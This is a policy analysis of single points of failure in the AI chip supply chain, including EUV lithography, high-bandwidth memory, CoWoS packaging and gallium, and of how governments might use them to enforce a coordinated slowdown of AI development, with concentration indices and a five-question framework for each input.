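# Single points of failure in the semiconductor supply chain as levers for slowing AI

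## How an AI chip is made and what makes a supplier a chokepoint

An AI chip is a processor built for training and running AI models in data centres. It is a package containing one or more logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, with stacks of fast memory beside them. Companies that train the largest models buy these chips by the hundred thousand. No company makes one alone. A Dutch firm builds the machines that print the finest circuit patterns, a Taiwanese firm does most of the packaging, and three firms supply the memory. China produces almost all of the world's gallium, a metal used mainly in servers' power and optical parts.

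A step like these is called a *chokepoint* because it has so few suppliers that whoever controls them can stop everything that depends on it. Governments have used chokepoints against rivals for some years. Several governments could also use one together to enforce an agreed limit on AI, which is why chokepoints interest people who want to slow AI development. Hardware appeals to them because it is physical, whereas anyone who has a copy of an algorithm can pass it on. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, cites Girish Sastry and colleagues for the view that computing power is unusually easy to govern because outsiders can detect it, withhold it and count it, and because so few firms produce it.

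### From design to server

The design takes the longest. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, described the company's Blackwell generation of chips and the industry around it as "the work of three years" in a keynote transcribed as *NVIDIA at COMPUTEX 2025*. Nvidia, an American company, supplies about 86 percent of AI chips by Akimitsu's figures. Its engineers lay out circuits with specialised software, and three firms (Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens) hold 74 percent of the market for that software. Nvidia owns no *fab*, a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers. In its annual report of February 2026, it names TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea as the makers of its wafers, and Samsung, SK Hynix (also South Korean) and the American firm Micron as its memory suppliers.

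A fab starts with a blank wafer, a disc of very pure silicon 12 inches across. Wafer makers slice it from an ingot and polish it flat, as STMicroelectronics' *The semiconductor* explains. Five firms make 90 percent of the world's wafers, and the largest, Shin-Etsu, is Japanese.

In the fab, a wafer goes through a cycle of steps 50 to 100 times, according to *Semiconductor Technology from A to Z*. Machines coat it with photoresist, a light-sensitive liquid. A lithography machine prints a pattern on the coating, and other machines then etch material away, add a new layer, or implant atoms that change how the silicon conducts. The finest layers require EUV lithography, which prints with extreme-ultraviolet light at a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and only ASML of the Netherlands sells the machines. Fabrication takes 14 to 20 weeks for an advanced process, a rough estimate from a staffing firm's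 guide, ALKU's *10 Semiconductor Manufacturing Process Steps to Enhance Business Efficiency*.

TSMC does most of this work. *Methodology*, the research group Epoch AI's notes behind a dataset on chip components, puts TSMC's share of world capacity at about 90 percent (range 85 to 95 percent) for the manufacturing generations that AI chips use, which the industry labels 5 nanometres and below. Once a wafer is finished, the fab or a partner tests it and cuts it into separate dies, which takes another one to four weeks.

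Meanwhile SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks memory dies vertically so that data can reach the processor fast enough for AI work. The next step, *advanced packaging*, joins these stacks to the logic dies in one unit, so it can't start until the stacks are available. TSMC's version for AI chips is called CoWoS. In a film Nvidia showed at the 2025 keynote, TSMC and two other packaging firms, SPIL and Amkor, attach 32 Blackwell dies and 128 memory stacks to one silicon wafer of fine wiring, enough for 16 chips with two dies and eight stacks each. Epoch AI allows about eight weeks for packaging, final assembly and testing.

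Together, these stages take 23 to 32 weeks from blank wafer to tested chip. The trade association ECIA gives a wider range for chips in general, from 12 weeks to more than six months. These timings are uncertain. Epoch AI has used 16 weeks in one estimate, and 10 in another, for the gap between the logic die and the shipment of the chip. Half a year is a reasonable working figure for the whole sequence, but how soon a stoppage would affect the supply of finished chips depends on where it occurred. If packaging halted, the supply would stop in about two months. If blank wafers stopped arriving, finished chips would keep emerging for about half a year, and longer if the fab had wafers in store. If ASML stopped delivering machines, fabs would keep printing chips with the machines they already had.

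Server assembly, the last step, makes a poor chokepoint. Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron, Pegatron, Dell and several others do much the same work, and if one withdrew, the rest could take over its orders. ASML's customers, by contrast, have no other supplier. A Blackwell rack holds 72 AI chips among 1.2 million components, and the next generation, Vera Rubin, has nearly two million parts per system, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang opens Computex with Vera Rubin in production*. Nvidia (2026) counts more than 350 factories in 30 countries among its suppliers. TVBS News reports that a redesign cut one stage of assembly from two hours to five minutes.

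### Measuring concentration

Near-monopolies are common in this industry. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*, an analysis by a Spanish think tank of the American-led chip alliance of that name, mentions more than 50 points in the chain where one region has over 65 percent of the world market. Some measure has to separate the severe cases from the mild ones, and Akimitsu uses the one that competition authorities use, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI). If $s_i$ is the market share of supplier $i$, written as a fraction, then

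$$\text{HHI} = 10{,}000 \times \sum_i s_i^2 .$$

In the HBM market, SK Hynix has a 57 percent share, and the other two suppliers have 22 and 21 percent. Squaring these percentages and adding the results (3,249 + 484 + 441) gives a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 4,174. American agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800, and a monopoly scores 10,000. Squaring gives large suppliers more weight, so SK Hynix accounts for more than three quarters of the HBM total. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same score, which for HBM is 2.4.

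| Step | Leading share | HHI | Equivalent number of equal suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud computing | 63% (top three firms) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip design software | 74% (top three firms) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 57% (SK Hynix) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| CoWoS packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 | 1.0 |
| EUV lithography machines | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1.0 |

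The first three columns come from Akimitsu, with values as of July 2026, and the last is calculated by division. Concentration increases further from the customer, towards the machines and raw materials. Cloud computing, where AI companies rent their chips, is below the American threshold, while packaging is at more than four times the threshold.

Akimitsu squares only the market shares of suppliers named in the data and treats the rest of the market as split among many tiny ones. CoWoS packaging therefore scores 90 squared, or 8,100. If one rival held the other 10 percent, the score would be 8,200, so this assumption makes little difference.

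The unit of counting matters more, because the gallium row counts countries and the others count firms. For an agreement between governments, the HBM figure is too low because SK Hynix and Samsung are both under South Korean jurisdiction. South Korea and the United States could reach an agreement covering all three HBM suppliers by themselves. Grouping the suppliers by home country gives South Korea 79 percent and the United States 21 percent, which raises the index to 6,682.

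### Why absence matters more than price

A concentrated supplier can raise its price or it can refuse to sell. Economists usually worry about the price. Akimitsu shows that for many chip inputs the price hardly matters, and the argument needs only one quantity, the input's share of the product's cost. Let $p_i$ be the price of input $i$, $x_i$ the amount that goes into one chip, and $C$ the cost of making the chip. The cost share is

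$$\theta_i = \frac{p_i x_i}{C}, \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\partial \ln C}{\partial \ln p_i} = \theta_i .$$

In words, a 1 percent rise in the price of the input raises the cost of the chip by $\theta_i$ percent. For memory this is a lot. Epoch AI estimates that in the last quarter of 2025 HBM made up 63 percent of the component cost of AI chips, packaging 15 percent and logic dies 13 percent. If the price of HBM doubled and designers went on using as much of it, component costs would rise by 63 percent. (The price to the buyer would rise by less in proportion, since Nvidia sells its chips for well above what the components cost.)

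Gallium is at the other extreme. Akimitsu calls its share of a chip's cost negligible but gives no number. If the share were 0.01 percent, a hundredfold rise in the price of gallium would make the chip cost about 1 percent more. No chipmaker would cut output over that, but production would stop if gallium were unavailable at any price.

A tax or tariff on an input that costs very little would therefore not slow AI down, however steep it was. One on HBM might have some effect, though companies competing to build data centres have so far paid very high prices.

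The same arithmetic also implies that a cheap input is hard to cut off, though Akimitsu does not draw this conclusion. A buyer who can afford a hundred times the normal price can turn to smugglers, recyclers, and refiners whose costs are normally far too high to compete. A cut-off therefore has to be nearly complete before it has any effect, and the incentive to evade it is enormous. Stockpiling is also easy, since the world produced only 909 tonnes of primary gallium in 2025, or roughly forty lorry loads.

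### What a market share leaves open

Concentration figures describe who sells today. They don't measure how long a determined buyer would need to find or build another source, so the table's ranking can be badly misleading on that point.

In Akimitsu's material on minerals, the supply with the higher score looks easier to replace. Gallium production scores 9,804, while the processing of rare earths (metals used in strong magnets) scores 8,100, the same as CoWoS packaging. Gallium is a by-product of refining alumina, the raw material of aluminium. Western plants refine about a third of the world's alumina and throw away nearly all of the gallium. To recover it, they would need to add a circuit to existing plants, and one assessment that Akimitsu cites puts the potential supply from existing bauxite and zinc processing at five times current production. Akimitsu sees no way to engineer around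 an interruption in rare-earth processing in the short term.

Some evidence weighs against the optimism about gallium. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped producing it when cheaper Chinese metal appeared, and a company that invested in recovery today would face the same risk unless a government guaranteed its sales. Most of the projects that firms have announced since 2023 have not moved past the announcement. The Elcano Royal Institute expects some dependence on Chinese refining to last at least a decade, but its estimate covers the whole range of minerals, and the dependence may well end sooner for gallium than for many of the others. The index contains nothing that would help settle the disagreement.

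A 90 percent share doesn't show whether Taiwan's government would order TSMC to stop. A chokepoint is useful only if some state is willing to close it. ASML halted sales of advanced machines to China, and South Korean firms, after direct pressure from Washington, held back memory sales to China and upgrades to their plants there. So governments will restrict even their most valuable companies, but under these restrictions the companies kept all their other customers.

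### Slowdown and denial

A chokepoint can be used for *denial* or for a *coordinated slowdown*. Denial means withholding an input from a rival while continuing to use it oneself. In a coordinated slowdown, the main states accept a limit on AI development for themselves as well as for others.

All the cases that Akimitsu and the Elcano Royal Institute describe are examples of denial. The institute calls American policy towards China a "moving gap", in which Washington allows the sale of chips that a newer generation has overtaken and tries to keep China between six and 18 months behind. At the start of the Biden administration the target was four to five years. China also practised denial when it began requiring licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned sales to the United States the following year.

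Denying one country chipmaking equipment need not reduce the world's supply of AI chips. A lithography machine that ASML is barred from shipping to Shanghai can go to Taiwan or Arizona instead. Slowing AI requires reducing the total supply, which changes the position of nearly everyone involved.

A supplier loses one market under denial but every market for the product under a slowdown, so it will lobby against a slowdown or ask for compensation. A state under denial has a strong reason to fund a substitute, whereas a state that has joined a slowdown agreement has promised not to. It may even open its factories to inspectors, which no target of denial would do, though it might still prepare a substitute quietly if it doubts that the agreement will last. Evidence from denial is therefore useful mainly for showing how fast a state can replace an input when it is trying hard, which is also roughly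 what would happen if an agreement broke down.

The state that hosts the chokepoint is on one side of a denial campaign, whereas in a slowdown it is also restrained and could start up again before anyone else. China would have to trust the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and the United States not to do so. China could withhold the minerals it controls in return, but only until the others can replace them.

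### Five questions to ask of each input

Market share answers part of one of the questions that decide whether an input could support a coordinated slowdown. There are five.

1. Who controls the input? The firm is only the beginning of the answer. Control may lie with the government where the firm has its headquarters, with the government of the country where the plant stands, or with a third government whose technology the plant uses. The United States claims this last kind of authority over foreign goods that firms make with American technology. The answer can also change while the market share stays put. NVIDIA's *The Engines of American-Made Intelligence* celebrates the first Blackwell wafer from TSMC's plant in Phoenix, Arizona. That wafer adds to TSMC's share like any other, but an order from Taipei would reach the plant only through the parent company, while one from Washington could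 reach it directly.

2. What is its *replacement time*, meaning how long would a determined state or firm need to make the input itself or do without it? This includes *qualification*, the testing that a fab does before it accepts a new material or supplier, which often lasts a year or more. A replacement may be worse or dearer than the original and still be good enough to break an agreement.

3. What is its *buffer time*, the period for which chip output continues after supply of the input stops? Stocks and machines already in place both add to it. Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory in January 2026, valued at what it cost to make. Epoch AI attributes 70 to 80 percent of this to AI processors, which comes to about 30 percent of what the four largest American chip designers spent on components in the whole of 2025. How much of the stock would be of use depends on which input had stopped.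 After a halt in HBM, Nvidia could still sell its finished chips, complete the 70 percent or so of part-built ones that Epoch AI assumes already have their memory, and use up the loose stacks in its stores. Buffer time concerns only new chips. The *installed compute*, the total capacity of AI chips already in use, goes on working regardless.

4. What is its *separability*, or how far can governments restrict the input for AI chips without also stopping phones, cars and other electronics? The inputs differ enormously here. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90 percent of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM in 2025, by the estimate of Epoch AI, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic wafers. A halt in HBM would fall almost entirely on AI. A halt in advanced logic would hit the other 88 percent first of all, which means phones, personal computers and network equipment.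 The contrast may soften. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) expects AI to take a growing share of advanced logic as designs such as Nvidia's Rubin move to the 3-nanometre generation.

5. Can the parties check compliance? A small number of suppliers helps, because inspectors would have few sites to watch. Public information would not be enough. TSMC does not disclose its packaging capacity, and Epoch AI has to rely on industry reports that put it between 65,000 and 75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025. A state could hide a tenth of that capacity inside the uncertainty. Where Epoch AI compared its own count of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers with that of another research firm, SemiAnalysis, the two differed by between 4 and 13 percent, depending on the quarter. To detect cheating on that scale, inspectors would need access to company records or to the factory floor.

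## Lithography machines

Restricting sales of EUV lithography machines would slow AI only gradually, even though ASML's monopoly makes them look like the best lever in the supply chain. Machines already delivered keep printing for years, and an older type of machine can print many of the same patterns with more effort.

### How an EUV scanner prints a wafer

The machine makes its light from tin. Inside a vacuum chamber, a generator shoots out about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second, each thinner than a human hair. A laser hits every droplet twice. The first pulse flattens it, and the second, far stronger, turns it into plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have lost many of their electrons. The plasma gives off light at 13.5 nanometres, and a curved mirror called the collector gathers it and sends it into the scanner.

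Nearly everything absorbs light of this wavelength, including air and glass, so the light travels through a vacuum and is focused by mirrors instead of the lenses used in older machines. Each mirror is coated with dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, each only a few nanometres thick. Every boundary between layers reflects a little light, and the layers are spaced so that these reflections add up to about 70 percent. The mirror absorbs the rest. If the light meets ten mirrors and a mask before the wafer, about 2 percent of it arrives ($0.7^{11} \approx 0.02$), which is why engineers care so much about the power of the source.

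The mask holds the pattern for one layer of the chip. It is also a mirror, with dark material wherever light should not reach the wafer. More mirrors shrink the image to a quarter of its size and project it as a narrow strip. The mask and the wafer move in step so that the strip sweeps over the whole pattern, which is why the machine is called a scanner. Then the stage moves the wafer, and the machine prints the next copy. The light changes the photoresist where it lands, and the fab bakes and develops the wafer to bring out the pattern.

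ASML's *Strategic report*, part of its annual report for 2025, lists a speed of 220 wafers an hour for the current standard model, or about one every 16 seconds. The company's finance chief remarks in ASML's *Financial performance* that a temperature change of a thousandth of a degree may matter a great deal at the precision these machines work to.

The point of all this trouble is the short wavelength. A formula called the Rayleigh criterion gives the smallest structure a machine can print, the critical dimension (CD):

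$$\text{CD} = k_1 \frac{\lambda}{\text{NA}}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the wavelength of the light, and NA is the numerical aperture, which measures how wide a cone of light the optics gather. The factor $k_1$ accounts for the rest of the process and cannot fall below 0.25 for dense lines printed in a single exposure. Immersion DUV machines use a wavelength of 193 nanometres and an aperture of 1.35, so their limit is about 36 nanometres. A standard EUV machine has an aperture of 0.33 and a limit of about 10 nanometres.

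### The suppliers inside the machine

Each EUV machine has more than 100,000 components, according to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026), a study for the forecasting group AI Futures Project. Outside suppliers provide about 80 percent of what goes into ASML's products, and the company lists its dependence on single-source components among its main risks.

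Cymer, an American firm that ASML bought in 2013, builds the light source for ASML's EUV machines. Trumpf, a German company, makes the laser that fires at tin droplets to produce the light. Carl Zeiss SMT, also German, makes the mirrors. It supplies EUV optics only to ASML, which owns 24.9 percent of it.

Germany and the United States, like the Netherlands, could therefore stop the supply of new machines. Germany could withhold mirrors or lasers, and the United States could withhold the light source. Production could restart only if all three governments allowed it. This partly answers the worry that the country hosting a chokepoint could break an agreement before anyone else, though it may not reassure China much, because the three countries are allies.

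### Why a ban on new machines works slowly

ASML sold 48 EUV machines in 2025, up from 44 the year before, along with 279 DUV machines. Four of the 48 were a newer type with a numerical aperture of 0.55, which ASML expects to enter volume production in 2027.

The number of EUV machines in use is less certain. Low and colleagues estimate that ASML has shipped hundreds. Few have probably been retired, because about 95 percent of the systems ASML has sold in the last 30 years are still in use.

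If the world had 300 EUV machines, a round figure used for illustration, sales of 48 a year would add 16 percent of that number each year. If governments banned all new sales, the fleet would stay at 300, about a third fewer than the 444 machines it would otherwise reach after three years. The ban would also take time to affect the supply of finished chips, because a new scanner must be installed and tested, and the wafers it prints then take half a year to become AI chips.

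Capacity can still grow past this cap because ASML sells upgrades that turn older systems into improved models. Its current standard machine prints 37 percent more wafers an hour than the model before it. If upgrades raised the speed of the whole fleet by that much, they would add as much capacity as two years of new machines. Further speed gains may follow, since ASML has demonstrated a 1,000-watt light source. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* gives a figure of roughly 600 watts for the sources now in production.

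A bigger problem is that the largest AI chip designers use only about 12 percent of advanced logic wafers, by Epoch AI's figure. They could triple their orders without any new scanners by outbidding the makers of phones and personal computers. A ban on machines alone might therefore not reduce the number of AI chips for years.

Parts and service are a faster lever. ASML employs around 10,000 people in customer support, and service and upgrades brought in €8.2 billion in 2025, a quarter of its revenue. EUV machines need more servicing than most. Tin debris gradually fouls the collector mirror and the droplet generators wear out, so fabs must keep replacing both.

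It is hard to say how soon an unsupported EUV machine would stop working, because no supplier has yet withdrawn support from a working fleet. Experience with older equipment suggests that owners would find ways to keep their machines running. ASML warns investors that customers may do more of the servicing themselves or find other firms to do it. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese fabs are already using third-party engineers and grey-market parts to keep older ASML machines running, in case the MATCH Act, a proposed American law, cuts off their support. They could also strip some machines for parts to repair others. TSMC's engineers could probably keep machines running longer than most, because they worked so closely with ASML that one of their directors spoke of "one team".

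ASML's PAS 5500 systems date from the early 1990s. Nearly all are still running, but ASML has had to redesign their electronics and recover knowledge that retiring engineers were taking with them. A thirty-year life seems to depend on this kind of support. EUV machines have far more specialized parts, so cutting off support might begin to reduce their output within months and stop it entirely after some years. This is a guess based on how the machines wear, and nobody has published a measured rate.

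A remote kill switch would stop lithography machines immediately. *Building the Pause Button*, a page by PauseAI, which campaigns for an international ban on superintelligent AI, says in passing that EUV machines have such switches, mostly in case of an invasion of Taiwan. The page doesn't explain how the switches work, who may use them, or whether a fab could defeat them by disconnecting the machines from the network. The remark is therefore weak support for PauseAI's conclusion that "in some important ways, the Pause button is already built". Governments negotiating a slowdown would want ASML to demonstrate the switch first. They would also need to agree on who could use it, since it would stop the machines printing phone processors and memory as well as those printing AI chips.

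### Reaching fine patterns without EUV

Immersion DUV machines print with a 193-nanometre laser, and a thin layer of water between the last lens and the wafer sharpens the focus. Their limit of 36 nanometres applies to a single exposure. A fab can get below it with *multiple patterning*, which means printing a layer in several passes. In one version, the fab prints every second line, etches those lines into the wafer, coats the wafer with fresh photoresist, and prints the missing lines in between. In another, it grows thin walls along both sides of each printed line and then removes the line, which doubles the number of lines but requires further exposures to trim the result.

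The industry's generation names no longer correspond to any measurement on the chip. The finest wires repeat about every 28 nanometres in a 5-nanometre-class chip and about every 40 in a 7-nanometre-class chip. In practice, a single immersion exposure can print lines only roughly every 80 nanometres.

- For the 5-nanometre class, 80 divided by 28 is 2.9, so the fab needs three interleaved exposures. One more cuts the lines into separate wires, which makes four.
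- For the 7-nanometre class, 80 divided by 40 is two. With the cut, that makes three.
- An EUV machine can print either layer, including the ends of the wires, in one exposure.

If a chip has ten such layers, EUV takes ten exposures, while immersion takes 30 for the 7-nanometre class and 40 for the 5-nanometre class. The ten layers are illustrative, and real processes mix several methods. The fab has to coat, develop, etch and measure the wafer again for most of the extra exposures.

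The loss in speed is smaller than these counts suggest, because immersion machines are fast. Tom's Hardware reports that ASML's best immersion machine processes 330 wafers an hour. At that speed, forty exposures take a little over seven minutes of machine time per wafer, while ten EUV exposures take just under three. About 2.7 immersion machines would therefore match the output of one EUV machine at the 5-nanometre class, and two are enough at the 7-nanometre class.

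The larger loss is in yield, the share of dies that work, because interleaved lines have to be placed precisely. ASML's best immersion machines align one exposure with another to within 2.5 nanometres, and an error of that size closes nearly a fifth of a 14-nanometre gap between two wires. If each extra pass spoils 1 percent of the dies, thirty extra passes leave 74 percent of the working dies that EUV would have produced. If each pass spoils 2 percent, they leave only 55 percent. AI chips lose more than most because their dies are large, and a large die is more likely to contain a fault.

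A state that wants chips badly enough could bear these penalties. ASML delivers roughly 130 immersion machines in a typical year. At 2.7 immersion machines per EUV machine, they could do the critical exposures of about 48 EUV machines, equal to ASML's entire EUV output for 2025. This estimate doesn't account for lost yield or the other work those immersion machines have to do. Even so, an agreement that covered EUV but not immersion would leave a large gap, at least down to the 5-nanometre class.

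There is good evidence that DUV immersion machines can make 7-nanometre-class chips. TSMC began volume production with them in 2018. Nvidia used that process for its A100 chip, and OpenAI trained GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, on 25,000 A100s, according to PauseAI. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, uses the same method today on machines it bought from ASML. The evidence is weaker for the 5-nanometre class. PauseAI cites a June 2024 report that SMIC could make such chips with DUV equipment, though with low yields. Two years later, Low and colleagues still treat 7 nanometres as China's most advanced generation.

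*Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the most advanced AI systems are possible only because of EUV. That may be right for frontier systems, whose developers want the most computing they can get from each chip and each watt. But AI development could continue without EUV, because a developer with only 7-nanometre chips could buy more of them and pay for the electricity to run them.

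### China's attempts to build its own

The Netherlands has never allowed exports of EUV machines to China. In response, China is trying to build its own EUV and immersion scanners, and the immersion machine is much further along.

In July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* broke the news that a state-backed company had started manufacturing DUV lithography machines. "Mass production" is a generous description, since Tom's Hardware reports about five machines for 2026, less than 4 percent of what ASML delivers in a typical year, and a plan for 20 in 2027. Reuters named the maker as Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company that has absorbed engineers from two older efforts: SMEE, which has worked on lithography since 2002, and Yuliangsheng, a start-up with links to Huawei. SMIC and two other chipmakers are due to receive the first machines, which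 they will test rather than use to make chips in volume.

The new scanner reportedly prints 28-nanometre-class chips in single exposures and could reach 7 nanometres, in theory even 5, with multiple patterning. Whether multiple patterning is economical depends on the scanner's speed and alignment error, neither of which is public. The Financial Times compared a Yuliangsheng machine that SMIC began testing in 2025 with a model ASML introduced in 2008.

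Many of the critical components still come from Japan, and late deliveries have held this year's output to about five machines. For now, Japan could probably stop the Chinese programme. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024. Building that many would take 36 years at five a year, or nine years at 20 a year.

Chinese chipmakers have so far avoided domestic scanners when they could get ASML's. One executive told the Financial Times in 2023 that "no chip manufacturer has ever dared to activate such a machine". But since the end of 2025, Beijing has required fabs to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from domestic suppliers, so new Chinese scanners will have buyers even if they perform poorly. Those sales would also help toolmakers improve their machines, which they do by watching them run on real wafers.

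Reuters described a Chinese EUV prototype, completed in early 2025 in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen, that had produced EUV light but not yet exposed a wafer, so it had made no chips. Its builders used parts from old ASML machines and other parts bought second-hand through intermediaries, and about 100 recent graduates take components apart to copy them. People in the project said it would have been nearly impossible without former ASML employees.

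In October 2026 Langdao Silex, a start-up in Shanghai, exhibited an EUV light source that it says is 90 percent Chinese-made. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, put its output at 15 watts. That is 2.5 percent of the power of ASML's production sources. If throughput fell in proportion, a scanner with this source would print five or six wafers an hour instead of 220. Another Chinese group, at the Harbin Institute of Technology, has reached about 100 watts by a different method. Langdao's specifications list more than 100 hours of continuous running, but EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai* (2026) cautions that the model on display may not have been the one those specifications describe.

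Langdao's staff expect to mass-produce their light source in three to five years. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) contrasts this with the view of experts who doubt that China can develop a viable EUV machine within a decade. The two forecasts are compatible, because the light source is only one part of a scanner. A weak source might even sell for use in inspection equipment before any Chinese EUV scanner exists. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University, told Jo that a Korean firm that makes light sources for inspection could truthfully announce a similar success, but that it would mean little for commercial chipmaking. Ahn suspects that China publicises its prototypes partly to persuade Washington that export controls are futile.

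Another Korean expert, Kwon Seok-joon of Sungkyunkwan University, is less doubtful. He expects a "Chinese ASML" within a decade, according to TrendForce's *Korean Expert Predicts “Chinese ASML” by 2030* (2026), though the headline gives an earlier date. Tom's Hardware and Low and colleagues collect several more predictions. Forecasters disagree mostly because they are predicting different things.

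| Forecaster | What would exist | When |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing's official target | First chips from the EUV prototype | 2028 |
| Reuters' sources | First chips from the EUV prototype | 2030 |
| Dylan Patel, SemiAnalysis | Wholly domestic DUV machines; EUV machines short of commercial use | 2030 |
| Langdao's exhibition staff | A light source in mass production | 2029–2031 |
| Low and colleagues | Immersion machines making 7-nanometre chips in volume | 2032–2038 |
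| Low and colleagues | EUV machines making 5-nanometre chips or better in volume | 2037–2044 |

It takes many years to get from a working lithography machine to volume production. ASML shipped its first EUV machines to researchers in 2006, and chipmakers began commercial production with them in 2019. Low and colleagues base their forecast on such gaps. Nikon delivered the first DUV machine for research in 1988, 30 years before TSMC's 7-nanometre production in 2018. Adding 30 years to the founding of SMEE in 2002 gives 2032, their earliest date for immersion lithography. For EUV, one of their methods adds 12 to 14 years to 2025, the date of the Shenzhen prototype.

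A forecast based on a single company's history can easily be wrong, as Low and colleagues acknowledge. China knows which approach worked, so it can skip the time ASML spent on xenon before turning to tin. It also has state money, stolen designs, ASML DUV machines to take apart, and AI, which ASML's engineers lacked in the 2010s. Low and colleagues treat AI as a large uncertainty but don't adjust their dates for it. That may be the weakest point of their estimate, now that AI systems do a growing share of technical research.

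China's supply base could hold it back. Zeiss and Trumpf led their fields before EUV work began, whereas many of the Chinese suppliers grew out of university projects. A delay in one component is enough to delay the whole machine. The late 2030s still seem a reasonable central guess for when China will have EUV in volume. The first useful machines could come several years earlier, since a government that had lost its other supplies might run scanners that no commercial fab would accept. Six machines with 100-watt sources could in principle match the output of one of ASML's.

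### The five questions for lithography

| Question | EUV | Immersion DUV |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls it? | The Netherlands; Germany and the United States through key parts | The Netherlands (98.7% of the market) and Japan |
| Replacement time | About a decade or more for China | About 6 to 12 years for volume production at 7 nanometres |
| Buffer time | Many years if only sales stop; perhaps months to a few years if service stops too | Many years, and longer than EUV without service |
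| Separability | Poor | Very poor |
| Can the parties check? | Yes for the machines; only with access for what they print | Harder, with more machines, a second-hand trade and Chinese production |

EUV and immersion machines both do worst on separability, because neither is used only for AI chips. EUV machines print phone processors and, increasingly, memory, including the dies that go into HBM. Immersion machines serve an even wider market, which Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?* describes as running from smartphones to cars and defence equipment. DUV machines also print most of the layers in chips whose finest layers need EUV. Withdrawing support for immersion machines would therefore stop the EUV fabs, as well as preventing chipmakers from using multiple patterning to work around limits on EUV. It would also do more harm to the rest of the economy than any government is likely to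 accept for the sake of slowing AI.

Withholding service might work better as a penalty. Governments could limit something closer to AI, such as finished AI chips, and let ASML service only the fabs that complied. Fabs would then have a strong reason not to cheat, because they would lose their phone-chip business too. The threat would be weaker against a country with its own scanners or a large store of spare parts.

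New EUV machines would be easy to count because ASML makes all of them, about 50 a year, and its engineers install them. Finding out what a machine prints would be harder. ASML's software calculates corrections for individual exposures, so inspectors could probably use a machine's records to count the wafers it had processed. To tell an AI chip from a phone chip, they would need to see the masks or the fab's production records, which chipmakers guard closely. ASML would have no records from Chinese scanners. Low and colleagues describe Yuliangsheng's operations as highly opaque, and a slowdown that relied on lithography would need inspectors inside the factories of Yuliangsheng's successor before production grew much beyond 20 machines a year.

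## High-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging

HBM and advanced packaging go almost entirely into AI chips, so governments could restrict either one while phone and car production continued. They could not do this with lithography machines. HBM is the better lever because several firms offer advanced packaging and its capacity roughly doubled in 2026, while memory makers could barely raise their output even after prices quadrupled.

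### Why AI chips wait for memory

Language models produce text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For each token, the processor multiplies its way through the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. The weights are far too large to keep on the processor. They sit in the memory beside it, and the processor has to read them again for every token. If a model has $P$ weights of $b$ bytes each, and the memory has a bandwidth of $B$ bytes a second, the speed for a single user cannot exceed

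$$\text{tokens per second} = \frac{B}{P \times b}.$$

Suppose a model has 70 billion weights of one byte each, or 70 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM and reads it at about 3 terabytes a second, according to *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025). Generating each token requires reading all the weights, so the H100 can produce about 43 tokens a second. Each token also requires about 140 billion operations, two per weight. The H100 can do roughly 2,000 trillion operations a second at this precision, so the calculation takes 0.07 milliseconds, while the reading takes 23. Doubling the arithmetic speed alone would not produce text any faster. The GB200, from the Blackwell generation, reads at 8 terabytes a second and could reach 114 tokens a second.

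Companies reduce the waste by serving many users together, so that the chip reads the weights once for all of them. But each conversation also needs a cache, a stored record of the text so far, which the chip must read too. The H100 in the example has 10 gigabytes left for caches. If each cache takes one gigabyte, the chip can serve ten users at a time. Reading all 80 gigabytes then takes 27 milliseconds per step, and the chip produces 375 tokens a second in total. The processor is still idle about 97 percent of the time. With more memory the chip could serve more users, so the amount of HBM matters as well as its speed.

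Training on existing text is affected less, because the chip can process thousands of tokens each time it reads the weights. In reinforcement learning, however, the model generates large amounts of text and learns from how well each attempt scored. Patel and colleagues call this kind of training the main driver of AI progress. A shortage of HBM would therefore slow the development of new models as well as the use of existing ones.

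Developers could recover some speed by storing each weight in half a byte, which would double the 43 tokens to 86. Patel and colleagues observe that developers relax such memory-saving measures whenever a new chip brings more memory, so they could probably save some memory by tightening them again. But they could not keep halving the size of the weights many times, and memory bandwidth is falling behind computing speed. A Micron engineer said in a talk, reported in the newsletter Fireside Alpha, that computing speed grows about threefold every two years, while HBM bandwidth only doubles.

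### Building a stack

HBM stores data in the same kind of cell as DRAM, the ordinary memory in computers and phones, but it is wired differently, with more than a thousand wires between each HBM stack and the processor. Naji, an analyst at the investment bank William Blair, puts the data rate of one stack of HBM3E, the generation used in Blackwell chips, at 1.2 to 1.3 terabytes a second. A module of DDR5, the usual memory for servers and personal computers, transfers 0.05 to 0.1 terabytes a second.

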